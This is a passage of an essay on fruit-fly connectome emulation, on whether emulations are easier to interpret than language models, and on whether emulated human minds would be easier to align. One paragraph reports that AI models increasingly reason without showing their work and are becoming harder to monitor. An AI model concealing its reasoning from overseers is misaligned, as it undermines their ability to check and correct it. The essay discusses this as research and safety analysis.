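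That threshold is close to the roughly 2% of a neuron's input that a pathway had to supply to drive the neuron in Minnick's model. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a pathway can run through intermediate neurons. But together they suggest that nearly all flies share the connections strong enough to drive a neuron by themselves, which would explain why one fly's connectome can stand in for others'.

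Connection sizes vary more. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such connections have fewer than 13. Even within FlyWire, a quarter of the 30-synapse connections on the left have 21 or fewer on the right. Mapping errors could explain about 65% of the differences between the two sides, and Schlegel and colleagues advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful.

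Some flies also have unusual brains. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes oddities among more than 6,000 imaged brains, including one with two DPM neurons on the same side instead of the usual one. According to *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain*, about 5% of ordinary flies lack the left-right difference in the navigation center that the rest have. The FlyWire fly has around 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side, compared with 1,917 in the hemibrain. Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that one brain's wiring diagram should be useful for studying any normal fly, but they name the mushroom body, which contains the Kenyon cells, as an exception.

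### Wiring and individual habits

Small differences in wiring can produce lasting differences in behavior. Researchers showed this in 2020 with flies that walked back and forth between two black stripes they couldn't reach. Some flies kept to a narrow, straight path and others wandered. Each fly kept its habit for days, but the habit wasn't inherited, since the offspring of the straightest walkers wandered as much as the offspring of the flies that wandered most.

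The team then imaged the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of cells in the visual system, in 103 of the flies they had tested. The more the wiring differed between left and right, the straighter the fly walked. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.67, which accounts for about 45% of the variation between flies. The correlation disappeared when the team silenced these neurons. Blocking vision in one eye, which makes the visual system less symmetrical, also made flies walk straighter.

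*A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich et al., 2025) lists a few similar findings. The left-right balance of synaptic sites in certain navigation-center neurons predicts which way a fly prefers to turn, and the number of synapses between two types of neuron correlates with how much a male sings. *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila* (Mellert, Williamson et al., 2016) reports that strains in which some nerve cord neurons often grow abnormally also have more flies that are slow to take off. This is weaker evidence because the strains also differ genetically in other ways.

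Churgin and colleagues gave flies a choice between two unpleasant odors, then recorded how their projection neurons responded to a range of smells. Differences in these responses explained about 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies. The team estimates that they would explain 46% if the measurements were perfectly repeatable, with a plausible range of 6% to 90%. The responses of receptor neurons, one step earlier, predicted almost nothing, so the synapses between the two types of neuron are a likely source of individuality. The density of a protein that marks release sites at these synapses also predicted preference, but it explained only 9% of the variation in 53 flies.

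These results are encouraging for emulating individuals, because they suggest that some habits are visible in the wiring. But even in the best case, more than half of the variation remains unexplained. Dopamine and serotonin also affect how much flies differ in their odor preferences, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how active those systems were.

### Is it the fly or the software?

To model one fly's habits, researchers have to map its wiring with errors smaller than the differences between flies. Current maps may not be accurate enough. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compares the internal compass circuit in four flies. For three of them, it also includes alternative versions of the same fly's wiring, made with different software, filters or stages of proofreading.

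The distance between two wirings, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how differently their synapses are spread around the compass's ring. The two most similar flies were 0.108 apart. Changing only the synapse-detection software shifted FlyWire's wiring by 0.084 to 0.090, so a difference between two maps could easily come from the software instead of the flies.

Yad and Nabila then trained a network on each fly's wiring to remember which way the fly was facing. After 40 time steps, the trained networks were off by less than 2°. When the researchers made every connection 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10° and 28°. When they moved the trained settings to another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82° to 92°, no better than guessing. They also trained some networks with noise to make them more robust, but the typical error was still 57° after they refitted about 30 numbers to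 the new fly.

The networks are fragile because they store a heading by feeding activity back into themselves, and the feedback has to balance almost exactly. As a simplified example, a loop that keeps 100% of its activity at each step can store a value forever, but one that keeps 99% has only $0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$ left after 40 steps.

Even so, an emulation may not need to match every synapse to within 1%. The wiring of the four real flies differs by much more than that, yet presumably all of them could keep track of their heading. Living circuits must therefore tolerate errors of this size or correct them. A model that included those corrections might need much less precise measurements than one without them.

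A convincing test of whether a model predicts an individual would need many flies with both recorded behavior and mapped wiring. The BANC fly has both, since Bates and colleagues recorded its strong preference for turning right before they mapped it, and Minnick's simulation uses its wiring. But a match with this one fly would be weak evidence by itself, because any model with a turning bias has an even chance of favoring the right, and the steering in the simulation depends on rules Minnick's team wrote.

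Recordings of neural activity from a mapped animal would help even more. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues called datasets that combine structure and function from the same individual "exceptionally rare". For one of the most promising, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed tasks. They were still reconstructing its wiring in October 2025, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025).

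### How far ahead could a perfect map predict?

Even a flawless map of one fly wouldn't let anyone predict its every movement, because small errors can grow. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the difference $\varepsilon$ between model and animal grows exponentially:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\, e^{t/T}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial error and $T$ is the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the prediction is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\delta$, it lasts for

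$$t^* = T \ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

Suppose $T$ is a tenth of a second and we can accept an error of 10%. A model that starts with an error of 1% is then useful for 0.23 seconds. Making it ten times more accurate adds $T \ln 10$, which is only another 0.23 seconds. Making the original model a thousand times more accurate extends the prediction to 0.92 seconds. I made up the value of $T$, and the real one probably differs from circuit to circuit.

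The formula is also too generous, because it assumes the model makes no new errors after the start. If wrong parameters add error at a steady rate $\eta$, then

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon}{T} + \eta,$$

and even a model that starts in exactly the right state lasts only $T\ln\!\big(1 + \delta/(\eta T)\big)$. Random events in neurons and synapses add error in much the same way, and better measurements can't remove it.

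Some errors grow more slowly. Yad and Nabila analyzed recordings of the compass in 15 flies and found that it drifts away from the fly's true heading. Over 40 seconds, the mean squared drift was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright visual cue. If the drift is a random walk, the average squared error after time $t$ is $2Dt$, where $D$ measures how noisy the compass is, so the error typically reaches $\delta$ after a time $\delta^2/2D$. Accepting twice the error would then quadruple the useful time, while in the exponential case it adds only 0.7 $T$. The cue's effect suggests that a model may stay accurate longer in a well-lit arena, where the same landmarks can correct both the model and the fly.

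### Why frequencies are easier than moments

A model that can't predict a fly's next turn may still predict how often it turns right. The BANC fly turned right in 70% of its 582 choices. Suppose each choice was independent, with the same 70% odds. Someone who knew the odds would do best by always guessing "right", and would still be wrong 30% of the time. But the typical error in the predicted share of right turns would be only

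$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{582}} \approx 0.019,$$

or about two percentage points, because chance deviations in individual turns mostly cancel out.

Similarly, two copies of a chaotic system that start in slightly different states soon diverge, but over a long run they usually spend the same share of time in each kind of state. Errors in the starting state therefore have little effect on how often each kind of state occurs, but errors in the parameters can change those frequencies. In the compass networks, changing the weights by 1% was enough to ruin the behavior.

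A model also needs the right amount of randomness. In Minnick's simulation, the signal that determines whether the fly approaches or avoids an odor varied by less than 1% between runs. A model that consistent might choose the same arm of a maze every time. Even if it chose the arm a fly prefers, it would wrongly predict that the fly always goes there.

### Measuring influence with a flickering laser

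To get the odds right, modelers need to know how strongly neurons affect each other in a living fly. Recordings alone can mislead them, since two neurons' activity may rise and fall together only because a third neuron drives both. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid this problem. The "effectome" is a map of how strongly each neuron affects every other, and the 2024 paper introduces the term.

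In the simplest case, a researcher makes neuron $X$ sensitive to light and shines a randomly flickering laser on it, while recording both $X$ and a possible target, $Y$. Other neurons may be affecting both of them, but those neurons have no connection with the random flicker, $L$. Any relationship between the flicker and $Y$ must therefore have passed through $X$, and the strength of $X$'s effect is

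$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(L, X)}.$$

If the laser raises $X$'s activity by 10 units and $Y$'s by 2, then $\beta$ is 0.2, whatever the other neurons are doing. Statisticians call $L$ an instrumental variable.

A fly brain has more than 10 billion pairs of neurons, so measuring them all this way would take an impossible amount of data. The team therefore uses the connectome to set a prior, or starting guess, for each pair that is proportional to its signed synapse count. Only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse, so nearly all the guesses are zero.

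The final estimate averages the guess and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose a noisy measurement for an unconnected pair gives 0.5, with a variance of 1, and the prior is 0, with a variance of 0.01. The estimate is

$$\frac{0/0.01 + 0.5/1}{1/0.01 + 1/1} \approx 0.005,$$

so most of the noise disappears. The prior is looser for pairs with many synapses, which lets the data count for more. In simulations based on 121,327 neurons, adding the prior made the squared error at least ten times smaller for the same amount of data.

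The prior could also hide real effects. Peptides let some worm neurons influence cells they have no synapse with, and this method would treat that influence as noise until a great deal of data showed otherwise. The estimates are also linear approximations, and Pospisil and colleagues expect the true effects to depend on the state of the nervous system.

The team also used the connectome to suggest which neurons to study first. Their model is $r_{t+1} = W r_t$, where $r_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at step $t$ and $W$ contains the scaled, signed synapse counts. For certain patterns of activity, called eigenvectors, multiplying by $W$ only scales the pattern by a number $\lambda$, so $t$ steps scale it by $\lambda^t$. A pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ still has 35% of its strength after ten steps, while one with $\lambda = 0.5$ has 0.1%.

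The longest-lasting patterns involve fairly small groups of neurons, which experimenters could study one group at a time. One group matches a circuit that other researchers had proposed for comparing opposite directions of motion. There are many groups to study, though, since the 1,000th largest $\lambda$ is still about a tenth of the largest.

### Recording and labeling whole brains

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. When the report appeared, nobody had recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Schons puts the largest single-cell recordings at about 80% of the neurons in larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in mice and 1% in fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues mention fly recordings of tens of thousands of neurons, which would be well over 1%. The two figures probably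 use different standards for telling cells apart, which is hard in flies because their nerve fibers are densely packed.

Calcium recordings also usually capture only 1 to 30 images per second and last from minutes to hours, often with the animal's head fixed. Schons's ideal is more than 40 images per second for hours.

Researchers have more time to work with dead tissue than with living tissue. Expansion microscopy lets them label proteins at synapses and give each neuron a molecular barcode, so that software can match pieces of the same cell across a gap. According to Schons, no connectome had molecular labels as of October 2025.

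### Proposed standards

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it has an accurate connectome covering roughly the whole body, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, synapses that can grow and disappear, several interacting systems of neuromodulation, and a time resolution of microseconds or better. Schons, who led their report, published a similar list in his own guide a month later, but asked only for milliseconds. The thousandfold difference suggests that these requirements are informed guesses, since nobody has yet built models with and without each feature to see which ones matter.

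The list also requires the same detail whatever the model is for. Shiu's model has far less detail and still predicts feeding reflexes well. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) calls for success criteria suited to specific goals, which seems more useful. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say that the field lacks standard tests, and they want future tests to include behavior in a body and responses to perturbations.

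Eon Systems wrote in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. It doesn't appear to have published one as of early December.

### From flies to mice and humans

Schons estimates that mapping a small brain costs about $100 per neuron, while a mouse brain would cost more than $1,000 per neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of the total. The human figure uses the mouse price, since nobody has a better one:

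| Animal | Neurons | Approximate mapping cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | $10 million |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | over $70 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | over $86 trillion |

Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about $14 per neuron. That isn't absurd, since the first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. At $14 per neuron, a human brain would still cost more than $1 trillion. Its images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain. In the largest human sample mapped so far, about a cubic millimeter, people had fully proofread only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

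Computing power is a smaller problem. Researchers have already run a simplified network the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, though it ran 120 times slower than real time.

Recording neural activity may be the hardest part to scale up. Collins, in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, thinks a mouse brain is probably too thick to record all its neurons at once. He suggests the Etruscan shrew as an intermediate step, because its brain is about a sixth the size of a mouse's and its cortex is thin enough to image from top to bottom. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all.

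Both Collins and Zanichelli's team therefore want researchers to learn how to infer function from structure in small animals, then apply what they learn to mammals. Some of those lessons won't carry over, such as whether glutamate synapses usually excite or inhibit. Zebrafish may be a better guide because they are vertebrates.

The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that researchers may reproduce a small animal's brain function within several years, and that people alive today might see a human brain emulated. The first forecast is hard to judge without knowing which behaviors the emulation would have to predict. If predicting reflexes is enough, fly models already partly succeed, but nobody has shown that a connectome model can reproduce the habits of the fly it came from.

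## Would an emulation be easier to interpret than a trained network?

Researchers can record from every neuron in an emulated brain, silence any of them and rerun the same moment, which nobody can do with a living fly. But they already have the same access to a language model, where they can read every number inside the network, change some of them and rerun the same text. So if an emulation is easier to interpret, the reason must be how its parts are organized.

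Interpreting a system here means explaining its behavior in terms of its parts well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. For short reflexes, a fly simulation seems easier to interpret than a language model. This advantage comes mostly from named neurons and sparse wiring, and is smaller for behavior the animal has learned.

### Names, wiring and past experiments

Neurons of the same type recur in nearly every fly, so once researchers match a neuron in the wiring diagram to a named type, they can look up what biologists have published about it. The matching takes work. Shiu and colleagues had fly lines for 138 cell types in the feeding region and needed to find the same cells in FlyWire. Two groups of researchers searched using partly independent methods, and the team kept only the 106 types on which both groups clearly agreed.

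Researchers can identify a neuron in a language model only by its layer and number. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes the model more likely to write "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the Gospel writer and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron with the same number in a newly trained model would probably do something unrelated, so researchers would have to label the new model's neurons from scratch. However, all copies of one language model are identical, unlike any two flies, so a label that is right for one copy is right for them all.

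Sparse wiring is a bigger advantage. Few pairs of neurons in the fly brain share a synapse, so only a few cells could directly affect any given neuron. In a typical language model, each layer reads from a shared set of numbers that all the earlier layers have added to, so almost any earlier neuron could directly affect a later one. The fly brain may also divide into many small, largely independent circuits, as Pospisil and colleagues found in their analysis of the connectome. If so, researchers could study the circuits one at a time.

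Language models use relatively few of their neurons at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed text raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But the neurons that matter change with the text and can't be predicted from the wiring.

Biologists know which fly neurons sense touch on the antennae and which ones trigger grooming. But knowing where signals enter and leave doesn't make a fly emulation easier to interpret than a language model, because the model's input and output are plain text that anyone can read.

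Decades of experiments give fly researchers a head start. Before anyone simulated antennal grooming, biologists had shown that four cell types (aBN1, aBN2, aDN1 and aDN2) could each trigger it, and that aBN1 and aBN2 were at least partly necessary. Nobody has a similar body of work on a new language model, though researchers can run experiments far faster on a model than on flies.

### Why some touch neurons barely activate a grooming neuron

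One result from the grooming simulation shows how names, wiring and earlier experiments can together explain what a circuit does. Johnston's organ, a sense organ in the fly's antennae, contains several groups of touch-sensitive neurons. In the model, the JO-CE group strongly activated the grooming neuron aBN1, while the JO-F group barely did. That difference is much larger than synapse counts alone would suggest, since JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F makes 78.

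The 78 synapses should have been enough. If every JO-F neuron fired 100 times per second and nothing opposed them, they would push aBN1's voltage toward a level above rest of about

$$78 \times 100\ \text{s}^{-1} \times 0.275\ \text{mV} \times 0.005\ \text{s} \approx 10.7\ \text{mV}.$$

The threshold is only 7 mV above rest, so something else in the model must be suppressing aBN1. About 27 inhibitory synapses active at the same rate would be enough to cancel the extra 3.7 mV.

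Shiu's team checked the prediction in living flies. They used light to activate each group of touch neurons and recorded calcium signals in aBN1. As in the model, JO-CE produced a strong response and JO-F did not.

The researchers then searched the connectome and found three inhibitory neurons that receive signals directly from JO-F and connect directly to aBN1. When they silenced all three in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1. In the model, JO-F therefore excites both aBN1 and the cells that inhibit it, so the two effects largely cancel.

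The wiring made this search practical because the researchers could use it to go straight to one set of three neurons. They had examined the 300 neurons that responded most to touch, which can form about 4.5 million sets of three. One simulated second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so simulating every set for one second would take that thread about 42 years.

The paper doesn't test the last step in animals. The imaging confirmed that JO-F barely activates aBN1 in real flies, but it couldn't show why. JO-F's synapses might be weak, or software might have assigned the wrong transmitter to one of the three inhibitory cells. Researchers could silence those cells in a fly while activating JO-F. If aBN1 still didn't respond, the model would have predicted the weak response correctly but got its cause wrong.

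The explanation is also incomplete. Activating JO-F does make living flies groom, so the signal presumably reaches the grooming neurons by a route that doesn't depend much on aBN1.

The missing experiment matters to a biologist who wants to know how the fly works, because that explanation needs testing in a fly. Someone who only wants to predict the simulation already has strong evidence, because Shiu's team silenced the three neurons in the simulation itself. Experiments on a living animal can show that an emulation is unfaithful, but they can't establish how the emulation works. The lack of a living original is therefore a smaller handicap for people who study language models than it may seem.

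### How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

Many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the team couldn't simply read a wiring diagram. Instead, they trained a second network to imitate the outputs of the original's neurons. Its 30 million "features" are usually inactive, and each often corresponds to a recognizable concept. The researchers labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them. They then calculated which features affected which others on this sentence, removed the unimportant ones and grouped the rest by hand.

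"Dallas" features turned out to activate "Texas" features. Together with features for "capital", these make the model more likely to write "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both guesses were partly right.

The researchers tested this chain in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer.

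The method has serious limits. The second network doesn't fully reproduce the first, so Lindsey and colleagues had to add error terms for whatever it missed. They also took as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

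The fly explanation is much more direct. It names three cells in the simulation itself, and anyone can look up their synapses. The chain from Dallas to Austin relies on an imperfect copy of the language model and on labels that people chose. But the language-model researchers explained something far more complicated than a touch signal that fails to get through. Shiu and colleagues didn't report how often a search like theirs finds such a simple cause, so we can't say whether it would succeed more than one time in four.

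### The chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that anyone can figure out how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this by applying standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. Another team had photographed it and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games. That simulation is a very good emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

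In one experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) would still start:

| Effect of the change | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Some of the 186 transistors carry out small general-purpose steps, such as part of an addition, that only *Donkey Kong*, of the three games, needed in order to start. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they are "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

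Other methods also gave misleading or shallow results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. Another method found the chip's clock signal, which reveals little about how the chip computes.

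Silencing neurons one at a time is a standard experiment in fly simulations. This is a problem for interpreting emulations, because a list of the neurons that feeding requires doesn't explain feeding, just as a list of the transistors that *Donkey Kong* requires doesn't explain the game.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which computation the chip was performing, or if they had known to look for a particular kind of circuit, such as one that adds. Shiu's team did both on a small scale in the JO-F study. They chose the input and the target neuron, then looked for inhibition that could cancel the excitation.

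Fly circuits may also be more specialized than the chip's. In one comparison in Shiu's model, only two of the hundreds of neurons that responded to sugar also responded to bitter taste. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing a single neuron can markedly change behavior in worms and flies. They warn against generalizing too readily from processors to brains, but they see little reason to think the methods they tested work better on brains.

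The chip study also gives no reason to think trained networks are easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording pointed out in 2017 that complex artificial networks were still hard to understand even though researchers had full access to them. They added that the brain may be just as hard to understand if it learns in a similar way.

### No design to check against

Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed because they knew how the chip worked. A small team had designed it, and engineering students learn how such chips work from the logic gates up. Nobody designed the fly brain, so researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against. An explanation could fit every experiment so far and still miss most of what a circuit does.

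Nobody designed the inner workings of a fly brain or a trained network, but the network has an advantage for interpretation because its developers know what they trained it to do and which data they used. They can also train another version to see what changes. Biologists can only infer what evolution favored in a fly, and they can't rerun evolution.

Without a design to check an explanation against, the best test is whether it correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. Replacing Texas with California was a good test because an incorrect account of the model probably wouldn't have predicted "Sacramento". Researchers can test explanations of an emulation in the same way. Each successful prediction makes it less likely that an explanation is plausible but wrong, although it doesn't show how much the explanation leaves out.

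### When a neuron's name becomes misleading

Named neurons help only if each simulated neuron does the same job as the real one, and training can change what a neuron does. In some of the visual models fitted by Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, Mi4 and Mi9 swapped roles. Someone who relied on the published biology of Mi4 would misunderstand those models, and a wrong name can be worse than no name because people may not think to check it.

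Trained interfaces create a similar problem, since they can do what people attribute to the brain model, as in *The digital sphinx*. One of that paper's reviewers warned that inserting a trainable network may make the exercise scientifically pointless, or at least make control experiments necessary. Another wondered whether a biologically meaningful model might be recognizable by its use of only a few neurons, since the sphinx used many. This would be a useful test if it works, but nobody seems to have tried it.

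Modelers can reply that fitting doesn't always destroy a neuron's meaning. They can reject models that disagree with recordings, and one recording sometimes rules out a whole group of models. They can also study the trained parts directly. The third reviewer suggested that how the sphinx's decoder turns a rhythm into coordinated steps might be worth understanding in its own right. But this means interpreting an ordinary trained network, so knowing the biology doesn't help with that part of the model.

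### Trained networks in late 2026

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the field's goal to an extremely precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team.

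The need for AI systems that are easier to interpret is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, says that models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative and that they can now solve harder math problems without showing their work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Some researchers have concluded that individual neurons in language models are easier to understand than most of the field had thought. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

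Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used AI agents to write short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given only a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is usually about something else entirely, so this is easier than distinguishing closely related passages. A harder test was to write new text that would activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

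Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in trained networks are already understandable. He reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. He also helped write the Goodfire study, so the two sources aren't independent. His work is disputed, as shown by the headline of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

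If these results hold up, researchers may not need a second network like the one used in the Dallas study, and emulations would lose part of their advantage. Researchers would still have to work out how thousands of readable neurons combine to produce a decision. Fly researchers face the same problem once a behavior involves more than a few cells.

### From reflexes to beliefs

Sparse wiring helps interpretation most when a signal passes through only a few neurons. In the current FlyWire snapshot, which leaves out the weakest connections, each neuron connects to about 19 others on average. If none of the paths overlapped, a signal could reach about 380 neurons in two steps, 7,300 in three and 141,000 in four, which is more than the whole brain. Many of those connections are too weak to matter, but the number of possible explanations still grows very quickly with each step.

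Knowing a neuron's name is also less useful for working out what an animal has learned. A biologist who knows that a neuron is a Kenyon cell knows that it takes part in learning about odors, but not which odors it responds to. No reference book could list those odors, because the inputs to Kenyon cells vary from fly to fly. The biologist would have to record from the cell while presenting different odors.

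Human beliefs and plans are probably more like what a fly stores in its learning center than like its grooming reflex. Knowing every cell type in a person's cortex wouldn't reveal that they believe Austin is the capital of Texas. That belief depends on what the person has learned, and nobody has a map of which neurons store it.

Researchers have made more progress on beliefs and plans in language models than in fly simulations. In the Dallas study, they found a piece of geographical knowledge in a model and changed its answer by editing that knowledge. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues also found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", that became active before the model began the line ending with that word. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading concepts that a model represents partway through its processing.

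Researchers would probably have to borrow these methods to find a belief in an emulated human brain. They could record the emulation's activity while it read or talked about many subjects, look for patterns that recur with each concept, and alter those patterns to see how its answers change. Knowing the cell types and wiring would help them decide where to look.

Researchers would also face two difficulties that are smaller with language models. The emulation's synapses would change as it learned, so labels could go out of date unless the researchers kept returning to a saved copy. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it. Experiments on the emulation could also be very slow. Researchers have already run a simplified human-sized network, and even that was far slower than real time.

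## Would an emulated mind be easier to align than a learned one?

People trust each other without examining each other's neurons because they know roughly what most people want and notice when someone they know well starts behaving oddly. Some researchers hope we could trust a copied human mind on much the same basis, even if its inner workings were as hard to interpret as a language model's.

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers align language models partly by training them to give answers that people rate highly. Marblestone and Payne worry in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that this training changes a model's behavior but not its internal drives. An emulated person would start with human drives, so developers would have to preserve good motives instead of training them in.

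### The case for copying a person

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman call emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with other kinds of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). An emulation's owners could test it in one situation, restart it from a saved copy, and test it in another. They could then give it only the kinds of work it had handled well.

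Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to screen people for antisocial tendencies and could do the same for emulations. He also thinks an unsafe emulation would be less dangerous than other unsafe AI, since the world already had seven billion minds of human ability and none had taken over. His argument seems right for one emulation running at human speed, but less so for thousands of fast copies.

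The owners could also compare the copy with the original person, a check that isn't possible for a language model. Because mapping the brain would destroy it, they would have to rely on earlier records and on people who knew the person.

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, expects a prosocial person to become a prosocial emulation, though he qualifies this with "supposedly". He suggests that fast emulations could spend many subjective centuries working out how to align other AI. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly brain model, says in the abstract of his 2026 talk, *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations*, that embodied emulations "may be a path towards aligned AI".

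Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that an accurate human emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, but it objects to what researchers would probably create along the way.

### Copying a brain or borrowing from one

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess seven ways that neuroscience might make AI safer, and detailed emulation is only one of them. It's easy to confuse emulation with approaches that take much less from the brain:

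| Approach | What comes from the brain | What developers or training supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation | Wiring, cell properties and activity, as far as anyone can measure them | Whatever nobody could measure |
| Embodied digital twin | Recordings of brain activity and behavior | A network trained to predict the recordings, and a virtual body |
| AI fine-tuned on brain data | Recordings used to adjust an existing AI system | Almost everything else |
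| Neuromorphic AI | Some principles of how the brain works | Everything else, including the goals |

The argument that a copy of a kind person will be kind applies fully only to the first row. A digital twin learns only what its recordings captured. Fine-tuning a model on brain data might help it handle unfamiliar inputs more as people do, but wouldn't give it anyone's conscience.

Eth draws the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Starting from AI designed from scratch, safety falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Safety rises steeply when the design is very close to a real human brain, because the copy also has compassion and other human values. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the curve because it has the brain's messiness but not its values.

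The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. But if its shape is roughly right, a project that gets most of the way to an emulation could be more dangerous than one that never starts.

### Are people safe enough to copy?

An emulation that preserved someone's values would also preserve their faults. Mineault and colleagues mention war, bias, and people's preference for their own group as examples. They say that even copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would raise difficult questions about identity and values. They recommend studying and replicating selected traits, such as the capacity for cooperation, instead of whole minds. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, includes the similar objection that human nature may not be a desirable template.

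Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person, because the public would argue about whom to upload. But he also discusses a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson in which market forces favor the most profitable workers, so companies would copy trustworthy people only to the extent that trustworthiness was profitable.

Good character may also depend on circumstances that uploading would remove. Ordinary people can't copy themselves, and others can usually stop them if they behave badly. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that enhanced emulations would be far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. Psychological screening could rule out some candidates, but nobody has observed how a person behaves with that much power over ordinary humans.

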